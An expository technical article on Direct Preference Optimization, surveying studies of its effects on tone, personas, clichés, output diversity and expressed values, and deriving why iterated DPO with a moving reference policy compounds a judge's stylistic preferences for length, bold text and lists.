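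GPT-4o's ratings suggest that the DPO comments were more encouraging than the teachers' own. They scored 0.99 out of 1 for positive tone, compared with 0.93 for the teachers' comments. For suggesting improvements, they scored only 0.16, half the teachers' 0.32. This may be an unintended effect of the preference pairs, but the study did not test for one.

In the classroom, assistants chose the DPO model's comment more often than GPT-4o's on the second assignment (29.7% against 21.1%) and the fifth (27.5% against 13.8%), with little difference on the third. A software fault spoiled the data for the fourth. The problems and graders changed every time, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model kept improving. Assistants still wrote at least about half of the comments themselves.

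### Personas

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used DPO to give a model a lasting character. They wrote a "constitution" for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to bring some levity to serious topics. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. Each student model (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answered the same prompts without any such instructions. The teacher's answers served as the chosen responses for DPO, and the student's as the rejected ones.

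In pairs like these, the wanted trait appears in nearly every chosen answer and few rejected ones, so the implied reward for it has no clear upper limit. The researchers used β = 0.1 and added two restraints: an explicit KL penalty and a supervised term that keeps the chosen answers likely. After DPO, they fine-tuned each model on 12,000 reflections and conversations that it wrote in its new character.

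To test whether the persona was more than role-play, the researchers told the models to drop any act and respond naturally, and a classifier guessed the persona from each answer. Models given a persona only in their instructions often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model had to continue it. DPO alone produced much of the effect here, but the full method was more reliable. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the second stage.

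Training also made the three students more alike. The researchers measured how often each model chose to express one trait over another, for about 150 traits. The average correlation between the students' rankings of these traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. This could be due to the persona or to the shared teacher, since all three students were trained to prefer GLM's answers to their own. GLM also judged which answers were more coherent, and may have favoured models that wrote like it.

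The personas mostly changed how a model answered, with little effect on its abilities. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own voice. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 65.3% with the loving persona and to 53.9% with the harmful one. The harmful persona's constitution required the teacher to give plausible but misleading advice, so many of the chosen answers were subtly wrong, and the student learned the errors along with the persona.

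### Creative writing and overused phrases

Training after pretraining improves stories on the usual tests but also fills them with clichés. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for a story 20,000 times in all, with no further instructions. Eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in some combination in 88.3% of the stories. More than half contained a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels.

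Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's public training data. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This makes preference data a plausible source of the habit. For DPO, however, they counted only the chosen answers. As with the bullets, the push toward a word depends on how often it appears only in the chosen answer compared with how often it appears only in the rejected one. If lighthouses were equally common in both, the pairs would imply no reward for them. The researchers also didn't train a model without these stories to see whether the habit disappeared.

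Developers can also use preference pairs to remove such phrases. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared a model's stories with human writing to list the words and phrases the model overused. When the model generates a listed phrase, their sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This removed every listed phrase without lowering writing quality, but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%.

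Each correction also yields training data: the text so far, the rejected token that began the phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. The two sides of each pair differ by a single token, the smallest possible difference. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on the same pairs with DPO and with their own method, final token preference optimization (FTPO). GPT-5 graded the writing. Lexical variety measures how many different words the model used, with the original model set at 100.

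| Training | Listed phrases | Reduction in their use | Writing quality | Lexical variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |

DPO removed most of the phrases but damaged the rest of the writing, and the damage grew with the length of the list. On a test of very long stories, the score fell from 51.3 to 26.9 when the list had 8,000 phrases. Closely matched pairs are therefore not enough to prevent this damage. When two answers differ only in their last token, the difference in their log-probabilities equals the difference between the scores the network gives those two tokens. The DPO loss therefore does not directly limit the scores of other tokens, which can shift because all the scores depend on the same parameters.

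FTPO adds a penalty for changing the other tokens' scores, and it stops pushing the scores of an acceptable token and the rejected one apart once the acceptable token leads by a set margin. It also raises the scores of several alternatives at once, so that one cliché does not replace another. Raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 1.0 also reduced the damage, but DPO then removed fewer of the phrases.

### Loss of variety

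A model can write good answers that are all nearly the same. Researchers measure this by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. Their main measure turns each answer into a vector representing its meaning and averages the distances between the vectors. Other measures count distinct sequences of words or estimate how many of the 16 answers are really different.

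They followed two versions of the model through the same three stages of training. Think, the reasoning version, kept 38% of the base model's variety of meaning after supervised fine-tuning. DPO lowered this to 34%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 38%. Instruct, the version that answers directly, kept 62% after supervised fine-tuning, 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining variety and more than a third of Instruct's.

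The training data probably explain much of the difference. Think's supervised data came from only two teacher models, which left little variety for DPO to remove, while Instruct's came from more sources. Instruct's preference data also had conversations and pairs judged by GPT models that Think's lacked. The comparison therefore can't give a fixed figure for DPO's effect on variety.

Counting different words would not have revealed the loss of variety in meaning. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 different ones before training and about 2.6 afterwards. Even so, a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On tasks with right answers, part of the lost variety consisted of mistakes,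 so losing that part was an improvement.

DPO played a larger part in the loss of stylistic variation in *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four successive versions of OLMo 32B the openings of some 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker* and compared the continuations with the originals. Variation in style among a model's five continuations of the same opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning, then to roughly 40% after DPO. Across different stories, variation in style was six times the human level in the base model, 84% of the human level after supervised fine-tuning and 49% after DPO. Some narrowing was useful because the base model was erratic as well as varied, but after DPO the model varied much less than human writers.

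The finished model's stories were also emotionally flatter. In them, 7.5% of sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20% in the human continuations, and 45% were neutral, compared with 29%. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the preference data or the method caused the changes at each stage, and they did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat. One explanation they discuss is that annotators tend to prefer familiar text. If so, the preference pairs would reward conventional stories.

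The choice of pairs contributes to the problem, so changing how developers pick them may help. Developers usually choose the best-scoring of several answers and reject the worst-scoring. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but chooses the rarest of the high-scoring answers and rejects the most common of the low-scoring ones. An answer can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability or because it contains unusual words. The setting ρ determines how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good.

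In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each trained model and counted how many names, cities and occupations were unique.

| Training | Unique, average of the three |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.4% |
| DPO | 20.4% |
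| Online DPO | 8.5% |
| DivPO, the new method | 45.0% to 45.7% |
| Online DivPO | 46.3% to 54.1% |

Online DPO reduced variety the most, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it slightly more than offline DPO did. The reward in this test was 1 for any correctly formatted answer and 0 for anything else, so no name earned more than another. At the exact optimum, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. The names in correctly formatted answers should therefore have stayed as varied as before, so the loss of variety came from the training process itself.

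For stories, greater variety came with lower reward scores. The models proposed keywords for a title, and the original Llama turned them into 16 short stories. With ordinary DPO, each set of stories contained 708 different words on average, fewer than the original model's 766. DivPO raised this to 814 at ρ = 30% and 921 at ρ = 50%. The reward model's score fell from 0.164 with DPO to 0.160 and 0.153, the last clearly below the original model's 0.161. At ρ = 10%, the score stayed close to DPO's, but the stories had only 737 different words. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes an earlier method that compares whole groups of answers, since variety is a property of a group. Models trained this way wrote fiction that scored higher for quality than fiction from ordinary DPO.

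### Manner and values

Training on tone might also change the opinions a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked expressed opinions by asking Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions at many points during training. The questions covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning set most of the models' stances early in training. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. DPO on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, had smaller effects. It made neutral answers 10 to 13 points less likely on abortion, immigration and climate change, and on the last two topics most of that probability shifted to opposing answers. The researchers consider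 these changes minimal, although a reader might notice a shift of ten points. They attribute the small effects to the preference pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs with clearly different positions, preference training did change the models' values.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments using survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. To test DPO by itself, they first fine-tuned models on an even mix of answers, which left the models close to neutral, and then applied DPO with an uneven mix.

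The models ended up more one-sided than their training data. If one group supplied 70% of the answers, the model matched that group on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either group. The effect was strongest after supervised fine-tuning alone and in training sequences that ended with DPO. It was weaker in sequences that ended with GRPO and when the models reasoned before answering. The models' opinions also shifted, though less, on questions absent from the training data.

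DPO was much worse than supervised fine-tuning at removing an opinion that a model already held. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every model back to neutral. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed data with a clear majority for the other group. This follows from the DPO formula. If each side wins half the pairs, the implied difference in reward is zero, so the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds, however lopsided they are. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the proportions in its data, so an even mixture pulls it toward even odds. The study used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how strongly the same opinions would appear in ordinary conversation.

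## How DPO came to be repeated, and why its effects add up

In the grading study, Woodrow and colleagues ran DPO again after each assignment, on comments from the latest version of their model. Developers of chat models had begun repeating DPO in late 2023, a few months after the original paper, so that the preference pairs would resemble the model's current writing. Many of them also made the latest model the new reference policy in each round. Extra rounds with the same reference policy bring the model closer to a fixed target, but updating the reference moves the target further from the original model every round, and a judge's slight preference can come to dominate the text.

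### Why preference pairs go out of date

As a policy changes during training, it stops writing answers like those in a fixed dataset. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that answers written by another model differ from the policy's own from the start. For example, GPT-2 Large gave much lower probabilities to text by PaLM 2 S, a newer model from Google, than to its own.

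Guo and colleagues tested online DPO with new pairs at every training step, using a small version of PaLM 2 as the policy and a larger version as the judge. On the Reddit summarization task, the win rate of ordinary, offline DPO fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Human raters preferred the online model's summary in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, with the rest tied.

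Fresh answers alone don't explain the gain, because the choice of judge also mattered. Humans had labeled the offline pairs, while a large model judged the new answers. When a model the size of the policy judged them instead, online DPO won only 36% of comparisons with offline DPO, against 82% with the large judge.

The judge's instructions also directly affected style. In a dialogue task, Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer helpful, very short answers, and average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the starting model's 3.19.

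### The loop and its four choices

Iterated DPO repeats the following steps:

1. Load a checkpoint to train, and freeze a model as the reference policy.
2. Collect two or more answers to each prompt, usually from the latest model.
3. Have a judge compare them, and record a chosen and a rejected answer.
4. Train the checkpoint on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the trained model as the latest one.

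The developer has to decide which checkpoint each round starts from, which model serves as the reference policy, who writes the answers, and who judges them. Early systems differed in these choices.

| Method | Reference policy | Who writes the answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO (December 2023) | Original model | Latest policy, sometimes paired with the original model | Reward model standing in for people |
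| Online AI feedback (February 2024) | Original model | Current policy, at every step | Larger language model |
| DICE (June 2024) | Last round's model | Latest policy | The policy's own implicit reward |
| Llama 3 (July 2024) | Presumably each round's fine-tuned model | Several models from earlier rounds | People |

Each round can start from the latest checkpoint or the original one. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) continued each round from the previous checkpoint. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) retrained the judge on all comparisons so far, then trained a new policy from the original checkpoint. DPO's exact optimum depends only on the reference policy and the reward, so in theory the starting checkpoint makes no difference. It matters in practice because training usually stops well before the optimum.

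Developers often use the same model as both the starting checkpoint and the reference policy. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes some experiments that use the previous round's model for both and others that use the original model.

Who writes the answers can determine whether repetition helps. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on conversations in which real users had shown satisfaction or dissatisfaction with a reply. In SPIN, the chosen answer was the reply that satisfied the user, and the rejected answer was the model's new one. In DRIFT, the chosen answer was the model's new one, and the rejected answer was the reply that had dissatisfied the user. In the paper's version of iterated DPO, the model wrote both answers but saw the user's complaint only when writing the chosen one.

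The starting model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, scored 49.1 on WildBench, a test built from real user requests. After two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples, it scored 37.9 with SPIN, 48.9 with iterated DPO, and 51.1 with DRIFT. SPIN always rejects the model's own answers, so it trains the model away from anything they have that the old replies lack, including improvements. DRIFT has the opposite bias, so every round reinforces any habit that is more common in the model's answers than in the old replies, whether or not a user would like it.

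### Early rounds, with people and with reward models

Companies had repeated RLHF before DPO existed. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic typically released new models to its crowdworkers every week to collect comparisons of fresh answers. Xiong and colleagues repeated DPO in the same way and tested whether doing so makes better use of a fixed number of labels.

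Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 77,000 comparisons, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Ordinary DPO used all the comparisons at once. Iterated DPO began with 25,000 and used the other 52,000 over three rounds, on pairs with one answer from the latest policy and one from the original model. The iterated model's average reward was 2.67, compared with 2.15 for ordinary DPO. GPT-4 preferred the iterated model's answers on 42 of 100 prompts and ordinary DPO's on 13. Each round also produced a higher reward than the last for the same KL divergence.

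Meta used six rounds for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in each round Meta started again from the pretrained model, applied supervised fine-tuning, and then ran DPO with β = 0.1. Annotators compared answers from two different models and sometimes edited the better one, which added a third answer that ranked above both. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. For DPO, it used mainly the newest ones, and only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". It also added a supervised term to the DPO loss to keep chosen answers from becoming less likely.

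Returning to the pretrained model did not erase the effects of earlier rounds, because much of the fine-tuning data consisted of answers that the best recent model had written and the reward model had selected. A model's habits could therefore return through the data. In early rounds, the developers found too many emojis and exclamation points in the data, as well as an overly apologetic tone. They wrote rules to remove or modify such examples and balanced the share containing phrases such as "I'm sorry". In later rounds, they also gave the model instructions about tone, style and formatting when it generated candidate answers.

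By 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had described fresh pairs as superior to fixed datasets in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, with the extra computation as the main drawback. Their method estimates which prompts would change the model most and generates answers only for those, which cut the computation to about a third without making training less effective.

### Why the effects add up

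Let π₀ be the original model and r₁ the reward implied by the judge's choices in the first round. The exact optimum of that round is

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_1(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the second round uses π₁ as its reference policy, the same formula applies with π₁ in place of π₀:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_2(x)}\, \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{1}{Z_1(x) Z_2(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y))/\beta}$$

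Every further round adds its reward to the exponent. After T rounds, the result is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left( \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y) \right)$$

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the same result for a related method that uses weighted fine-tuning instead of the DPO loss.

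The formula holds even if the judge changes between rounds, in which case the rewards of all the judges add up. With one unchanged judge, the sum is simply T times r, and

$$e^{T r/\beta} = e^{r/(\beta/T)}$$

So T rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/T. Five rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent in this sense to one at β = 0.02, even though the developer never changed β. Each round also raises the limit on the KL divergence from the original model. For rewards between −R and R, the earlier limit of 2R/β becomes 2RT/β after T rounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it rises from 20 nats after one round to 100 after five.

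If the reference policy is always π₀, the rewards do not accumulate, because every round has the same optimum, π₀e^(r/β)/Z. New pairs can still improve the estimate of r, and further training can still bring the policy closer to that optimum. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) therefore treats the choice of reference policy as a way to set the strength of regularization. Updating the reference policy each round limits how far the policy can move in that round, but not how far it can move over many rounds.

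The effects add up because each round starts with a new reference policy. Suppose the judge prefers answers with a certain feature 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1, and the first round has taught the policy exactly this preference. The implicit reward for the feature, measured against the original model, is now 0.1. This matches the judge's preference, so training on new pairs would not push the policy further on average. If the latest model becomes the reference policy, all implicit rewards return to zero. Answers with and without the feature then count as equally good in the loss, and training adds another 0.1. This would happen even if the developer reused the old pairs, so the accumulation doesn't depend on fresh answers.

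*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, a method that repeats DPO without the original judge. The latest model writes several answers, which are ranked by its own implicit reward, measured against the model before it. The best and worst answers form the new preference pair. At the exact optimum, this implicit reward equals the previous round's reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The new round therefore repeats the original judge's preferences, and their effects add up because the reference policy moves each round. Chen and colleagues found that the first set of chosen answers was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They added a length penalty to remove the difference and mixed in some of the original preference pairs.

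With exact optimization and an unchanged judge, the rounds have a definite destination. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that each round reduces the KL divergence between the policy and the one that is best for the judge. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a rate. In the notation used here, the average reward after T rounds falls short of the maximum by at most

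$$\frac{\beta}{T} \ln \frac{1}{p_0}$$

for a prompt on which the original model writes one of the judge's favourite answers with probability p₀. At β = 0.1, the limit is 0.23/T if p₀ is one in ten and 1.38/T if it is one in a million. An answer that is 100,000 times rarer thus needs only six times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

### A slight preference over five rounds

The table continues the earlier example, in which 10% of the original model's answers have the feature, the judge's preference is 52.5% to 47.5%, and β = 0.1. The shares come from the formulas above and describe exact optimization, not a real training run.

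| After round | Reference: last round's model | Reference: original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% |
| 4 | 86% | 23% |
| 5 | 94% | 23% |

With a moving reference policy, each round multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by about 2.7. The odds start at 1 to 9 and end at about 16 to 1, so nearly every answer ends up with the feature. The judge still has the same slight preference for the feature as at the start, and would pick an otherwise equal answer without it almost half the time.

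A developer who tracks only the KL divergence from the current reference policy would miss most of this change. In the fifth round, the model moves 0.04 nats from its reference policy, less than the 0.07 nats in the first. The divergences measured in each of the five rounds sum to 0.42 nats, but the final model's divergence from the original is 1.96 nats, because KL divergences do not add the way rewards do.

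### How real runs depart from the arithmetic

Developers usually train for only one or two passes over each round's pairs, at a low learning rate, so the policy stops short of the optimum. If each round covers half the distance to the optimum on the log-odds scale, the feature's share reaches 58% after five rounds with a moving reference policy, instead of 94%. With a fixed reference policy, the share keeps rising toward 23% as long as each round continues from the previous round's checkpoint. A few rounds can therefore show steady growth even though the target stays the same. This may be why answers kept getting longer in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, who used a fixed reference policy. Average length rose by half in the second round but by only 8% in the third.

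Training on the best and worst of several answers, a common practice, can speed up the change. If the judge's scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of eight answers are on average about 2.5 times as far apart as two random ones. In pairs where only one answer has a given feature, a small bonus for that feature then has about 2.5 times the effect on the log-odds that the chosen answer is the one with it. If the chosen answer has the feature in 52.5% of such pairs when they are drawn at random, it has it in about 56% when they are the best and worst of eight. If the model fits the 56% exactly, two rounds shift the feature as much as five rounds on random pairs.

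Coverage also matters, because a pair provides information about a feature only if exactly one of its answers has it. For two random answers, this happens in 18% of pairs when 10% of answers have the feature, in about half when 45% do, and in 11% when 94% do. The judge's preference is therefore easiest to learn in the middle rounds, and the final approach to 100% is likely to be slower than the formula predicts. For a feature that appears once in a thousand answers, 10,000 pairs would contain only about 20 useful ones. Repeating DPO can help, because a successful early round makes the feature more common in the next round's data.

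### Repairs that act on the reference policy

The simplest fix is to keep the original model as the reference policy, but this also limits improvements that the developer wants. Several methods instead update the reference policy more slowly or on a schedule.

TR-DPO updates the reference policy during a single run. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes two forms of the method. A soft update mixes the current policy into the reference policy, while a hard update replaces the reference policy at regular intervals. The related method sDPO splits one dataset into parts and makes the current policy the reference policy for the next part. Both methods can improve results, but they do not hold the model near its starting point. If training reaches the optimum between hard updates, each update has the same effect as starting a new round of DPO, so the judge's preferences accumulate even within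 a single run.

Another option is to penalize movement from both the original and the latest model. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives an update of this kind. In the example above, if a quarter of the penalty is tied to the original model and the rest to the latest one, the share is 23%, 39%, 53%, 63% and 70% after rounds one to five. It eventually levels off at 86%, the same share that a single round at a quarter of β produces. Any fixed penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far the share can rise, though the limit may be very high if the penalty is weak.

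In TPMM-DPO, Fu and Xue take a weighted average of the parameters of the models from all the rounds so far and use the merged model as the next reference policy. They learn the weights from preference pairs, with an added term that discourages relying on a single model.

A rough calculation shows how merging might slow the accumulation. Suppose merging averages the log-odds of every model, including the original, with equal weight. Averaging parameters does this only approximately. The total shift after T rounds is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T times that of the first round, instead of T times. The feature reaches 52% after five rounds instead of 94%. The total shift has no upper limit, but each round adds less than the one before.

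Fu and Xue tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds, using Anthropic's dialogue data and β = 0.1. They had a reward model judge the new answers, then reversed some of its labels at random. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-nano preferred each version to the original fine-tuned model.

| Labels reversed | Iterated DPO, rounds 1, 2, 3 | TPMM-DPO, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
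|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

Ordinary iterated DPO improved in every round when no labels were reversed, though by less each time. When 10% of the labels were reversed, it declined in the third round. Fu and Xue attribute this to errors that pass from one reference policy to the next. Exact optimization would not produce this decline, because a judge with 10% of its choices reversed still prefers the same answers, only less strongly. The decline must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as errors in what the model learns from 12,000 prompts.

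The last row fits the formula better. When 70% of labels are reversed, the judge on balance prefers the worse answers, and the model gets worse each round as that preference accumulates. Merging slowed this decline but did not stop it.

The learned weights account for much of the benefit. With 10% of labels reversed, a plain average of the models reached 63.7% in the third round, while learned weights reached 68.4%. The plain average also did worse than rDPO, which corrects the loss for the rate of wrong labels and reached 65.9%. Without the term that spreads the weights, the full method reached only 63.0%, so the strength of that term mattered too. All these results come from one small model.

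They also measure how well the method copes with random errors, but a judge's taste in style is not random. Averaging several models partly cancels errors that differ from round to round, but the judge's taste pushes every round in the same direction. TPMM-DPO gives more weight to models that assign higher probabilities to the judge's chosen answers than to the rejected ones. If the judge prefers long or enthusiastic answers, the models that have moved furthest toward them may receive the most weight in the next reference policy.

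## Repeated rounds with an unchanged judge: longer and more formatted answers

When the judge stays the same from round to round, repeated DPO moves a model's style toward what that judge prefers. Most judges in use when developers began repeating DPO favoured long answers, bold text and lists, and in experiments from 2024, models moved toward all three.

### What judges favour

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. For each feature, they collected 200 answers that had it and made a second version of each without it. A judge with no preference would pick each version half the time. The table shows how often three judges picked the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. ArmoRM and FsfairX are open reward models built on Llama 3 8B.

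| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 98% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 75.75% | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Emojis | 86.75% | 55% | 15% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

(By the paper's own count of wins and ties, GPT-4 Turbo's figure for lists is 71%.) All three judges strongly favoured bold text, but FsfairX would push a policy away from emojis, while GPT-4 Turbo would push it toward them.

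These percentages measure how consistently a judge favors a feature, not how large a difference in quality that feature can outweigh. If two answers differ only in bold text, a judge that gives bold text almost no weight can still pick the one with bold text every time. But formatting can outweigh content. Zhang and colleagues print two cases in which GPT-4 ranked one answer below another, then ranked it higher once it had bold text or lists, though they don't say how often this happens.

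People share some of these preferences. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160, a difference of 20%. When GPT-4 judged answers in the AlpacaEval benchmark, the preferred answers were 36% longer. People also chose answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often, but showed no preference for emojis or links. The two datasets contain different answers, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.

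*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' choices on the same rewritten pairs of answers, with 100 pairs for each feature and three people judging each pair. The models chose a list over ordinary prose 89.5% of the time and a wordy answer over a concise one 60.1% of the time. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority on about 15% of pairs for lists, but on more than half for jargon and vague answers. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

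The largest set of human votes comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 of its votes on 116 models. For each feature, they measured the difference between the two answers and estimated how much a one-standard-deviation increase in that difference raises the odds of winning, controlling for which models wrote the answers.

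| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more formatting of every kind. Once the model included everything, lists no longer had a statistically significant effect, and length raised the odds by 8.3%. An 11% rise from even odds gives a win rate of 52.6%, almost the same as the slight preference in the earlier five-round example. The votes can't prove that bold text caused the wins, since answers with more of it may also be better in ways nobody measured.

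### Newer judges

Many newer judges still favour formatting, but fewer of them favour length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models the same content in ordinary prose and in markdown, a plain-text code for bold text, headings and lists. On a scale from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always markdown), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

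The same five models differed more over length. The length test used only 50 pairs, each with an original answer and an expanded version nearly three times as long. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answer.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports results for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answers that experts had already compared. The correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict never exceeded 0.011. The answers in these pairs differ in quality as well as length, so a low correlation doesn't show how a judge would treat pure padding.

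Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested padding directly on 500 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized them and rejected some better answers once they were padded. The instructions told every judge to ignore length. Repeated rounds with one of the newer judges might therefore make answers shorter, but none of these three studies trained a policy to test this.

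### How a reward model acquires a taste

A reward model can learn a strong preference from very few pairs. Zhang and colleagues took preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair in which either answer had bold text or a list. A reward model trained on the rest picked lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without the list.

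| Added list pairs, as a share of the data | How often the reward model picked lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. So few were enough because the rest of the data contained no evidence about lists. Only pairs that differ in a feature provide evidence about it, and here all such pairs favoured lists. An ordinary dataset would already contain thousands of pairs in which a list won or lost, so 100 more would probably matter much less.

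### Three rounds with the same reward model

To test how such biases affect a policy, Zhang and colleagues made one reward model favor both bold text and lists, then used it as the judge throughout training. The policy was a version of Llama 3 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. It wrote five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair.

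Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts in a single round, and the starting model wrote all the answers. Iterated DPO split the same prompts into three sets of 20,000. In each round, the latest model wrote the answers and became the new reference policy. Both methods used the same number of reward model scores. The researchers also trained a policy with PPO against the same reward model.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
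|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterated DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

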